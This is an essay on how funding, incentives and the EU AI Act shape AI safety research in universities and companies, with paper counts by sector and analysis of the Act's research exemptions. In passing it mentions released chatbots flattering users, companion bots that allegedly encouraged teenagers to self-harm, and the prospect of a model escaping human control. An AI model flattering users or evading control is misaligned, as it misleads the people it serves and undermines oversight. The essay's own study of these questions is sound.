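# How regulation and funding shape AI safety research in universities and companies

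## What universities and companies are rewarded for in AI safety research

AI safety research studies how to find, understand or reduce harm from AI systems. It ranges from how developers train models to how finished products affect their users. The field includes mathematicians who study why a trained network behaves as it does and sociologists who count how often a hiring tool rejects older applicants. Some authors use the term only for a narrower area, such as preventing catastrophes, and their results apply only to that area.

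Universities, companies, charities and governments all carry out AI safety research. A law can require a study or make it so burdensome that nobody begins it. A grant can put three people to work on one problem while a closely related problem has none. This raises the questions of how rules and money move academics from one topic to another, and how the different rewards of universities and companies change what a rule achieves. The answers to both depend on what researchers stand to gain. Economists have studied the rewards of science for about sixty years, but seldom in relation to AI, so most of their evidence applies to AI safety only by analogy.

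### The sectors

Academic research is done at universities and public institutes. Grants pay for most of it, and colleagues judge it mainly by what its authors publish. Corporate research is done at companies that build or sell AI systems. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes a decisive shift of AI research from universities to private laboratories, which have the data, computing power and engineers. Whether the two sectors also study different questions has to be measured.

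Where researchers work is only a rough guide to how they will behave, however. In *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) distinguish open science from commercial technology by the rules an institution uses to allocate resources for inquiry. They reject more obvious markers, such as the kind of knowledge, the source of the money or the name of the employer. They reasonably argue that a definition cannot explain any difference between university and company research if it already contains that difference. They also admit that many examples do not quite fit.

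Two such rules mostly separate universities from companies: who chooses the research question and what happens to the results. They also help to classify institutes that are neither. *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* (David, 2003) groups foundation-funded research with publicly funded science because both work under norms of disclosure, and sets defence research apart because outsiders cannot freely see its findings. By that reasoning, a nonprofit AI safety institute that relies on foundation grants and publishes its results is close to a university department, though its staff usually have no teaching salary to fall back on when a grant runs out.

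Government institutes are harder to classify. Barba Navaretti and colleagues count public laboratories that disclose their findings, such as agricultural research stations, among the producers of public knowledge, but point out that government decides how much to spend there and on what. These laboratories share their findings as universities do, but are told what to study, as company laboratories are. A government body that tests unreleased models, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, may also have to withhold some of what it learns, and to that extent it resembles defence research.

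### Credit and profit

Research is hard to pay for by the hour because an employer can see whether a scientist turns up at the laboratory and supervises students, but not whether the scientist is thinking well. The employer therefore has to reward results. A paper that exactly repeats an earlier one earns its author almost nothing, whereas, in David's comparison, a second miner who brings up a ton of coal earns about as much as the first. Academic pay therefore tends to have two parts. A fixed salary, tied to teaching, protects the researcher against the large risk that exploratory work fails. The researcher is also rewarded for being first, through reputation, promotion, prizes and easier access to research money.

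Scientists have to show what they found to claim they were first, so the wish for credit leads them to disclose their results. Because other scientists give the credit, researchers also tend to choose problems whose solutions will help their peers. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a New Economics of Science*, analysed this system using game theory in which players hold different information. They concluded that it works fairly well overall for increasing reliable knowledge, but that the race for priority causes many inefficiencies in how effort is spread across fields, programmes and time. In AI safety, the race probably discourages replication, because a team that confirms another team's claim that a model is safe gains very little, even though the confirmation makes the claim much stronger.

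David argues that a company, by contrast, must keep a discovery secret or hold an exclusive right to exploit it, such as a patent, in order to profit from it. Publishing the discovery gives that advantage away. Companies do still publish, and Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that a firm will share its work openly when it expects to capture enough of the resulting value.

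Bryan and Teodoridis report an argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu that firms will underweight risks to society and democracy because those risks do not directly affect their profits. They also observe that competition can produce safety as a side effect. A firm that wants to sell a better coding assistant has to make its model easier to control, whether or not it cares about safety. Together, these points suggest that research that makes a product do what its buyer wants can pay for itself, while research that uncovers harm to third parties pays only if the company would otherwise lose money through lawsuits, regulation or bad press.

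### Who chooses the project

The main difference between universities and companies may be who controls the research, rather than how secret it is. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, built a formal model in which anyone can buy and protect an idea at any stage, and they still found a use for universities. They define academic research by scientists' freedom to choose their projects and how to tackle them, whereas in a company the owner or manager chooses. Scientists like having this freedom and ask for extra pay when they don't have it.

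The simplest version needs only a few symbols. A scientist who works on the practical line has a chance *s* of carrying an idea to its next stage, where it is worth *V*. A scientist with a free choice takes the practical line with probability *a*, and otherwise goes after something more interesting that leads nowhere commercially. The ordinary wage is *w*, and a scientist who must do the less attractive work wants an extra *z* for it. A university pays *w* and can expect a return of *asV* − *w*. A firm can always insist on the practical line, so it expects *sV*, but it has to pay *w* + (1 − *a*)*z*, since applicants foresee that with probability 1 − *a* the boss will send them where they would rather not go. Subtract one return from the other and the firm comes out ahead exactly when

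*sV* > *z*

or, in words, when the expected value of the practical work exceeds the scientist's dislike of doing it.

The choice between academic and company scientists then depends on how far the idea is from market. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that would be worth $10 billion if ten successive stages all succeed. At the last stage, wages are tiny compared with that value, so it matters more that every scientist works on the assigned task. At the first stage, if the other nine stages have a combined one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, success is worth only about $10 million. Wages then matter more, and it may be better to hire an academic for $100,000 a year than a company scientist for $200,000, even if the academic sometimes works on other things.

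The wandering can also be valuable. In an extension of the model, it sometimes opens up new lines of research that a company would not pursue because they lose money at company wages. Suppose a firm owns an idea with one application two stages from market and a more basic one five stages away. It may put all its scientists on the near application even if the distant one would be worth more at academic wages. As evidence, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed firms, mostly in biotechnology and software. Only one of them changed its core business between its first business plan and the third year after it went public. Aghion and colleagues call this suggestive but not a sharp test of their theory, which seems fair, since a firm may stick to its business for many reasons.

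Applied to AI safety, the model implies that a filter for a chatbot due out next quarter belongs in a company, and a theory of how networks acquire their goals belongs in a university. This is an inference, and its weakness is that *V* in the model is the market value of a finished product. Some safety research never leads to a product, however many stages it completes, so the company's advantage in focus doesn't apply to it.

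Evidence supports the assumption that scientists will accept lower wages for more freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the several job offers that each person received before accepting one, because firms that let their scientists publish may also hire better scientists, who earn more anywhere. Aghion and colleagues report that Stern found substantially lower wages for recent biology PhDs in jobs that encouraged publication or promised some freedom to pursue their own research agenda. Stern separates two possible effects on wages. Scientists' taste for science lowers them, but doing science can also give a firm access to discoveries it can use commercially, and the firm may share that gain with its scientists, which would raise wages.

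Scientists differ widely in how much they value being able to publish. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, asked about industry jobs that allow or restrict publishing. Some respondents would have given up publishing for no extra pay, while others wanted substantial compensation. Those who valued papers mainly for their help in the job market wanted less than those who valued them as a way to advance knowledge, and abler and better-trained scientists wanted more. If AI researchers resemble these biologists, a company that forbids publication will be able to hire some researchers for little or no extra pay, but will lose many of the strongest or have to pay them much more. The survey can't support an estimate of how much more, because the market for AI researchers may work quite differently.

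### How an academic might choose a topic

Aghion and colleagues begin with an academic who has complete freedom and no incentives, which they call an extreme caricature. They acknowledge that citations and prizes encourage real academics to do useful work. Bryan and Teodoridis describe a more pragmatic researcher, who aims at particular journals and considers how a project will affect their reputation, which topics are likely to win grants, and how much research tools cost.

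It helps to write these considerations down as a sum. The formula below is a bookkeeping aid and has no standing as an established model:

value = *pG* + *R* − *c* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance of winning a grant, *G* is the grant's value, *R* is the scientific credit the researcher expects, and *c* is the cost of the research. The compliance cost, *k*, is the time, money and legal risk of finding out whether a rule applies and meeting it. All of these except *p* are measured in researcher-months. A researcher-month is one month of one person's full-time work. The value of credit is the number of months of work the researcher would give up for it.

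A hypothetical researcher is considering two topics. Topic A is to test an AI hiring tool and then release the model. Topic B is to study small open models, which anyone can download.

| In researcher-months, except *p* | Topic A: hiring tool | Topic B: small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a grant, *p* | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value of the grant, *G* | 24 | 16 |
| Expected grant, *pG* | 6 | 4 |
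| Scientific credit, *R* | 8 | 7 |
| Research cost, *c* | 9 | 8 |
| Compliance cost, *k* | 1 | 0 |
| Value | 4 | 3 |

The researcher picks A because it comes out one month ahead of B. Without any chance of a grant, A would come to −2 months and B to −1, so credit alone would not justify either topic. The choice of A therefore depends on the grant, and a modest rise in the compliance burden or a fall in the odds of funding would change it.

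The credit term, *R*, must account for the risk that another group publishes first. If the researcher thinks there is an even chance of this, and the loser gets nothing, then an *R* of 8 represents a full prize of 16. The calculation is also crude in other ways. It subtracts the whole research cost whether or not the grant arrives, which is accurate only if the researcher would do the work without the grant. It treats a one-in-four chance at 24 months as equal to a certain six months, though a young researcher whose contract is about to end may value them very differently. It also leaves out curiosity, which Stern's job-seekers valued enough to accept less money. A researcher for whom the extra interest of topic B is worth more than one month will rightly choose B.

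A company that sells the hiring tool would calculate differently. It seeks no grant and has little use for credit, but it has sales to protect. Suppose a new rule adds one month of compliance work on the tool. The academic's topic A falls from 4 to 3, level with B, while the company may recover the cost of that month through the price of its product.

### Cases that cross the line

In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker of the University of Washington. Chesterman and Loy stress that a corporate laboratory conceived, executed and funded the DeepMind work, which predicted the structure of proteins. Company researchers can therefore earn academic credit in about its purest form. Such exceptions are less rare than the usual division between academic and corporate research suggests. Aghion and colleagues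 cite a US National Science Foundation survey in which private enterprises performed more than 22 per cent of the country's basic research between 1993 and 1997.

A company team that publishes freely therefore belongs partly to both systems. Its members earn credit from their peers, and the company gets scientists who will work for less and who hear of useful discoveries early. But the team has no guarantee that its freedom will last. Aghion and colleagues discuss firms such as 3M and Google, which apparently let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests, and distinguish formal authority from real authority. The manager always keeps the formal right to direct the work, but whether the manager uses it depends on whether finding out what the scientists are doing is worth the effort. In their model, managers make more of that effort when more money is at stake, so the scientists'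 freedom should shrink as a project nears the market. A safety team could publish for years on questions remote from any product, and first be refused when it writes a paper about a flaw in an AI model the company is about to sell. Until then, an outsider cannot easily tell the team from a university group.

A professor with a part-time company post poses the opposite problem, because two sets of rules govern one person. Suppose a professor spends four days a week at a university and one at an AI company. The approach of Barba Navaretti and colleagues suggests classifying each project rather than the professor: if the company picks the question and can stop the paper, the project is corporate research, even if the paper carries the university's name. This works for the company day but is less helpful for the four university days. On those days the professor is free to choose topic A, but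 may be aware that the hiring tool belongs to the company and that a damaging result could mean losing the company post. The table above has no row for this risk.

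## What universities and companies study

Professors with part-time company posts also complicate any count of what the two sectors study, because each of their papers has to be assigned to one sector. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) assigned each author a single employer. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. The papers' authors worked at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

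Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies' safety research increasingly focuses on models before release, and that neither companies nor universities publish much about the harm released systems do. The second conclusion has better support, but neither explains why researchers chose their topics.

### Counting papers by sector

AI papers often have dozens of authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divide credit for each paper equally among its authors, regardless of author order. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI receives credit for half a paper and half of its citations. Without this fractional counting, a single Google engineer on a thirty-author university paper would give Google credit for a whole paper. If an author lists several employers, Strauss and colleagues use one that is in the sample, but this rule doesn't settle how to count a professor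 who works for both Stanford and Google.

Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, where Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites. To find the safety papers, they first searched for 23 terms, including "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "evaluation", which roughly halved the collection. They then used an OpenAI language model to check from the title and abstract whether each remaining paper concerned safety or reliability, which ruled out about two-thirds of them.

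The language model also put each safety paper into exactly one of eight categories, including alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, privacy and security, and post-deployment risks.

| Adjusted for shared authorship | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
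| Safety and reliability papers | 438 | 255 |
| Safety share of all papers | 12% | 16% |
| Papers on high-risk areas | 217 | 67 |
| High-risk share of all papers | 6% | 4% |

The universities published more safety papers, but the companies devoted a larger share of their output to safety. The sectors differ more in the kind of safety research they do. Alignment and testing dominate the companies' work, while research on ethics and bias is far more prominent at the universities. Google DeepMind also publishes a good deal on privacy and security, which Strauss and colleagues connect to its interest in selling secure cloud services.

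Most of the corporate research in these figures comes from Google DeepMind, which accounts for 969 of the 1,527 company papers and 58 per cent of the company citations. OpenAI has only 64 papers and Anthropic only 62, but OpenAI's average 278 citations each and Anthropic's average 131. For safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities.

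However, citations measure attention, which a paper can attract for reasons other than originality. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, analysed AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Among papers from 2015, those by company-only teams were 74 per cent more likely than those by university-only teams to be in the most-cited tenth five years later. But university teams scored higher on novelty, measured by how unusual a paper's combination of references was. Company teams also tended to cite other company teams. The data cover AI in general and end before ChatGPT, but they are a good reason not to treat the companies' 119,845 citations as a measure of their contribution.

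### Harm in real use

The figures of 6 and 4 per cent come from a separate keyword search, in which Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for eight areas where they consider the risks of deployed AI high. The universities published more than twice as much as the companies, so the last two columns of the table show each count as a share of the sector's total output.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
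|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The universities' lead comes almost entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. Companies publish on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, at twice the universities' rate. This fits the idea that research pays for itself when it makes a product do what its buyer wants. Invented facts make a model worse for its buyer, whereas much of the damage from misinformation falls on people who didn't buy the model.

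Universities and companies hardly differ in the remaining areas. Both neglect the ways a chatbot can influence its users, with 16 university papers and 6 company papers in more than five years. None of these papers covers addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots, although families have sued Character.ai, which offers AI companions, over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Academics have no chatbot sales to protect, so commercial incentives can't directly explain why they study chatbots' influence on users so little.

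### Weaknesses of the count

Keyword searches include some irrelevant papers and miss some relevant ones. The language model classified only 18 per cent of the finance papers and 26 per cent of the medical papers as safety research, so a paper that adapts a model to read company accounts could count as work on a high-risk area without examining any risk. The medical search terms include "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper that mentions only patients. With just eight company papers on misinformation, a few such errors would noticeably change the comparison.

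The keyword figures are also easy to misread. In the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), a summary for general readers, the same team wrote that 96 per cent of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before deployment. But the other 4 per cent is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. A rough correction is possible because the team's data include the proportion of papers in each area that count as safety research. If those proportions are the same in both sectors, about 12 per cent of company safety papers and 19 per cent of university safety papers touched on a high-risk area. Universities still lead, but neither sector neglects these areas as completely as the 96 per cent figure suggests.

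A more basic problem with the eight categories is that Strauss and colleagues call one of them "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", so every paper the language model puts there counts as pre-deployment research by definition. Several well-cited papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, ended up in alignment and other categories, even though released chatbots flatter users every day. Bias research may have the same problem. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be dealt with before release. The language model could easily file a company paper on reducing bias through training under alignment, which would make the company look less interested in bias than it is. Strauss and colleagues don't report having people check the labels, so nobody knows how often this happened.

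The counts also contain errors, but most are small. The text gives 57 university papers on medicine, while the table gives 53. The table's columns add up to 220 high-risk papers for universities and 70 for companies, but the text gives 217 and 67, perhaps because some papers fall into two areas. Using the table's totals leaves the universities' share at about 6 per cent and raises the companies' share from 4.4 to 4.6 per cent.

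More importantly, the collection lacks a usable record of OpenAI's 2022 paper "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", which has about 13,000 citations. Including this one paper would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 citations by nearly three-quarters. Strauss and colleagues also did not collect papers from Meta's website. Both gaps make the companies look less influential than they are.

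The choice of institutions limits the results further. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counts AI safety articles from around the world. Its *AI safety* page lists Carnegie Mellon first for 2019 to 2024 with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588, the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494, MIT with 452 and Stanford with 445. The sample of Strauss and colleagues leaves out the two Chinese institutions and all other universities outside the United States. Their "academic research" comes from six rich universities that compete with AI companies for staff, and less wealthy universities may choose quite different topics.

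Finally, a count of publications misses the research that companies don't publish. Published output fell between 2023 and 2024 at several of the institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind, so publications may reflect company research less accurately now than they did in 2020.

### Older and newer counts

*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed version of the study, used the same papers and period. More recent data come from *Literature Landscape of Government, Academic, and Industry Efforts* (Oh, Chin and colleagues, 2026), which examined 54,628 AI papers from 2021 to 2025. It found that 16.8 per cent addressed some aspect of trustworthiness, reliability or security, and that nearly all of those dealt with algorithms and their implementation. Oh, Chin and colleagues were most concerned about the lack of research on whether a military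 or other critical mission can continue when its AI is under strain. The US National Security Agency funded their work.

Oh and colleagues also used a language model to sort papers, but they had people check the labels and measured how well the raters agreed. Their result supports the view that researchers concentrate on the model and neglect the setting in which people use it. But they don't compare companies with universities, so their result can't confirm the difference that Strauss and colleagues found.

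Older estimates of the field's size are much smaller. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported ETO's finding that safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research. Among papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, the share was 5 per cent. ETO later added data for 2023, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* describes an especially large jump in safety research that year.

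The apparent rise in safety's share of AI research, from 2 per cent to nearly 17, mostly reflects differences in how the studies define safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that the field has no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it, so ETO wrote its own. Oh and colleagues counted security and reliability in general, and Strauss and colleagues looked only at generative AI. Each figure can therefore support comparisons only within its own study.

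### Why the topics might differ

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic events. They give the example of OpenAI, which early on studied how people misused its released models and later shifted its attention towards existential risks and profitable applications. This is a plausible reading of one company's history. However, the institutions in the counts differ in their data, staff, equipment and beliefs as well as their rewards, and any of these could produce a difference in topics.

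Companies hold records of what users ask and how models answer, along with reports of what went wrong, while outsiders have only a few collections of chat logs and the incidents that reach the press. This difference in access could explain why academics publish so little on the behaviour of released chatbots. But it should also make companies the leading source of such research, and they aren't. The gap between what companies could study and what they publish is the study's best evidence that incentives matter. Strauss and colleagues argue that detailed logs may reveal bias or manipulation, and that no firm wants to advertise such liabilities. However, a company might study these harms thoroughly and keep the results internal. Its incentives would then be suppressing only publication, which would call for a different remedy than if they were preventing the research itself.

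Researchers' beliefs could produce the same pattern without any pressure from managers. Someone who thinks that a future model might escape human control has good reason both to work on alignment and to join a company that builds the most capable models. If enough researchers do this, company output will lean towards alignment. Strauss and colleagues also trace these ideas to university centres, including Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The more widely academics share these ideas, the less the ideas can explain a difference between the sectors.

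A third possible explanation is that universities and companies hire people with different skills. A large university has doctors and economists on its staff, which may be why the universities lead in medicine and finance. An AI company mostly hires people who can build and train models, and they tend to choose problems they can solve that way. Companies also have the computing power for such work.

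Some of these explanations overlap with incentives. If a company hires engineers because it earns money from models, its incentives affect its research through the skills of its staff. The same is true of data that a company withholds because it fears lawsuits. A statistical study that compared only researchers with equal skills and data would therefore miss part of the effect of incentives. Beliefs are different, since a researcher may have held them for years before choosing an employer.

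Following people who change sector could help explain why universities and companies study different topics. Strauss and colleagues mention that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back. If researchers dropped bias research soon after joining a company and resumed it on their return, their beliefs and skills would be unlikely to explain the change. This test would be imperfect because some people change jobs in order to change topics. A law or grant programme that affected only one sector would provide a better test, if someone measured how much each topic was studied before and after.

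### What researchers say holds them back

A more direct approach is to ask researchers why they avoid certain work. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The questions covered human research, which collects data directly from people through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork. Much post-deployment research depends on it. A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for a model) can show that a chatbot flatters its users, but researchers have to study the users to find out whether they become dependent on it.

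Respondents in every discipline rated human research as more valuable than their own current practice suggests. They also rated how much various barriers had affected them, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Concerns about publication and careers averaged only about 1. In the bookkeeping formula for choosing a topic, this suggests that the cost of the research, *c*, deters these researchers more than a lack of scientific credit, *R*. However, people may be reluctant to admit to career motives, and career pressure can also cause a lack of time, since a researcher who needs three papers this year has no time for a slow project.

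One of the researchers interviewed had a fully developed proposal for a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, but lost a major grant and could not cover the estimated $300,000 cost. Another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. These are two people's figures for very different projects, so the gap may not be typical. But even a much smaller gap would push an academic without a large grant towards benchmarks.

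Researchers' training also affects what they study. Technical researchers reported more uncertainty about how to do human research (an average of 1.9) than sociotechnical researchers (0.9), who study AI together with the people and institutions around it. Technical researchers also collaborated less with other disciplines and saw a smaller advantage in human methods. Several interviewees described supervisors or institutions that discouraged such work or saw no value in it. One doctoral student, whose supervisor mainly wanted better benchmark results, planned to include topics the student considered important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A count based on titles and abstracts could easily misclassify that student's papers.

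The study explains academic choices better than corporate ones. About 71 per cent of respondents worked in academia, most recruitment went through a single conference, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that industry was underrepresented. Interview volunteers were probably more sympathetic to human research than the field as a whole. Bo and colleagues write that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI concentrated "until very recently" on evaluating what their models can do. Bo and colleagues also cite company papers from 2025 and 2026 on how people use AI, so the corporate neglect of users that Strauss and colleagues measured up to March 2025 may already have begun to lessen.

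Academics have an advantage in studying people because universities have ethics boards to approve the work. Interviewees from companies and non-profits said that the lack of a formal ethics review process made such studies harder for them, especially when the research was risky. A policy manager at one non-profit gets round this by paying for student fellowships at universities.

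## When AI law applies to university research

An ethics board can approve a study without settling whether AI law applies to it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, raises this question most often. Article 2 applies the Act to anyone who supplies an AI system or a general-purpose AI model in the Union, wherever they are based, and to providers abroad if people in the Union use their system's output. A laboratory in Boston that offers its model to European users therefore has to check whether the Act covers its work, just as one in Berlin does.

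Several provisions of the Act exempt research. Lawyers disagree about whether those exemptions still apply once researchers publish what they have built, and there is no case law on the question yet.

### Systems, models and providers

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Almost anything a machine-learning group builds fits this definition. A model on its own, such as a file of the numbers a network has learned, is not a system, but it becomes part of one when someone adds other components, such as a page where visitors can type questions. Wernick and Meding (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that even a website demo can count as a system. The difference matters because the Act's high-risk duties apply to systems, while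 its general-purpose duties apply to models.

The EU AI Act imposes few duties on most AI systems. It bans some practices, including social scoring and certain techniques that exploit people's vulnerabilities. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. General-purpose models have their own rules, with stricter ones for the most capable models. Chatbots and systems that generate images or text must also meet transparency rules. A research group that trains a network to classify galaxies, for example, has none of these duties.

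Providers have the heaviest duties. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The definition includes public authorities and "other" bodies, so a university can be a provider. A university that develops a system or model becomes a provider only when it supplies the result to someone or begins to use it.

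"Placing on the market" means making a system or general-purpose model available in the Union for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to its first user, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose, whether or not the activity is commercial. A university that builds a program to mark exams and uses it on its own students has therefore put a high-risk system into service, even if it doesn't supply the program to anyone else.

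Under these definitions, only a system can be put into service, so a developer becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the market. The Act is inconsistent on this point, because its main research exemption also refers to models being put into service.

### The exemptions

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The University of Girona's guide *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation* treats this as two conditions, both of which a tool must meet. Its developers must have made it only for research, and its users must use it only for research. A commercial chatbot therefore stays under the Act when a psychologist uses it in an experiment. The second half of Recital 25 supports this reading, since it keeps any other AI system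 used in research subject to the Act, although recitals only explain a law's purpose and are not binding.

Article 2(6) does not mention universities. Wernick and Meding report that some commentators would accept work by a company unit such as Google Health as scientific research in some circumstances. A university project that aims to develop a product, however, may not meet the "sole purpose" condition.

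Under a separate exemption in Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The EU AI Act's *Recital 25* includes product-oriented work in this exemption, so a company can experiment freely as long as the finished product complies. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. To run one on a high-risk system, a developer needs a formal testing plan or a place in a regulatory sandbox, which is a controlled trial supervised by an authority. The definition of general-purpose models, in Springlex's text of *Article 3 Definitions*, similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

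Open-source release removes only some of the Act's requirements. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules. Under Article 53(2), providers of open-source general-purpose models can skip much of the technical documentation but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

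The exemptions are narrowest for prohibited systems, which safety researchers may have good reason to examine. If a laboratory wants to study a manipulative product that a company has already released, Article 2(6) doesn't cover the product, because the company didn't develop it solely for research. Wernick and Meding warn that the laboratory could be liable merely for using it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans that raise this problem directly, one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material and one on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban on abuse material allows for defences under national law. A recital gives the example of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, when it is done to check compliance with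 the ban. The ban on intimate images has no equivalent defence, but researchers could still test for such images with volunteers who agree to be depicted.

### Whether publication ends the exemption

Wernick and Meding argue that normal academic publication can bring a project under the Act. The exemption in Article 2(6) refers to developing a system and putting it into service, but not to releasing it to the public. They infer that the exemption protects a laboratory only when it uses its own system or hands it directly to a research partner.

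Wernick and Meding's next premise is that uploading a model can count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free, because supply doesn't require payment. They doubt that a researcher could defend the upload as part of research, because the Oxford dictionary defines research as systematic inquiry aimed at contributing to knowledge, and that inquiry can be complete without an upload. This is the weakest step in their argument. Other scientists can't check a claim about a model they can't run, and the phrase about contributing to knowledge fits publication at least as well as private study.

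Major conferences such as NeurIPS encourage authors to publish their code and models, which is the last premise of Wernick and Meding's argument. Their conclusion describes publication as a requirement, but encouragement is enough for the argument. If most researchers publish their models, and publishing a model can place it on the market, many may lose their exemption without noticing. Wernick and Meding add that the duties could then extend to the whole project, including work done before the upload. ICML's ethics rules require authors to comply with the AI Act, so a mistake could also cause trouble with the conference.

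Article 2(6) allows a milder reading. It exempts the system itself, whereas Article 2(8) exempts an activity up to a certain moment. None of the Act applies to a system that qualifies under Article 2(6), arguably including the rules on placing it on the market. A laboratory that shares its system only with other researchers would then keep the exemption. The exemption would be harder to defend if the laboratory uploaded the system for anyone to use for any purpose, because it could no longer be confident that research was the sole purpose.

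The European Commission, which proposed the Act and enforces parts of it, says the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before an AI is marketed or put into operation. Wernick and Meding quote this statement and agree that research before release is exempt, but they ask whether a scientific upload counts as such a release.

Whether EU AI law applies to university research depends largely on what counts as "commercial activity". Under the Commission's *Blue Guide*, a manual on EU product law, authorities should judge this case by case, considering the type of product, the type of supplier, the supplier's intentions and how regularly they supply the product. Non-profit bodies can act commercially, but occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists normally don't count. A doctoral student who uploads one model with one paper looks like an occasional supplier, whereas a university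 centre that releases a new version every few months for many business users looks much more commercial, even if it charges nothing.

Wernick and Meding prefer a broader reading in which "commercial" includes professional activity. They argue that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as product safety, that it names public authorities among possible providers, and that many high-risk uses are in government. They say a narrow reading would let public bodies avoid the Act's requirements. However, a public body can also become a provider by putting a system into service, even without commercial activity. A welfare office that builds and uses its own benefits system would therefore be covered on either reading. The narrow reading would mainly exempt public bodies that give AI away without using it themselves, most obviously academic researchers.

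Wernick and Meding show that a cautious university lawyer can't rule out the risk that publication triggers the Act, but they don't show that it usually does. They give examples of research on regulated kinds of AI but don't estimate how common such research is. Most machine-learning papers may concern neither a high-risk system nor a general-purpose model, in which case the dispute about publication makes little difference to them.

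They ask the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation, and suggest ways to reduce the risk in the meantime. A laboratory could publish only a model's weights, since the high-risk duties apply to systems, not models. It could also state that the release is intended solely for scientific research, or restrict other uses in the licence. However, a general-purpose model restricted to research does not count as open source under the Commission's guidelines, so it loses the partial exemption in Article 53(2).

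The Omnibus did not change the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8). People affected by the Act have asked for more detailed guidance on them, according to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website. Wernick and Meding write that the Commission accepted the need for such guidance in its Omnibus proposal, but mainly because of medical research.

### A fine-tuned model

Suppose a laboratory downloads an open general-purpose language model, trains it further on conversations chosen to make it flatter users less, and uploads the new weights with its paper. If this makes the laboratory the provider of a new general-purpose model, it has duties that a small research group would struggle to meet.

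Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model of a given size, the computing power needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the laboratory would need more than about 5 trillion to pass the threshold. A small project might plausibly use 100 million, about one 50,000th of that amount.

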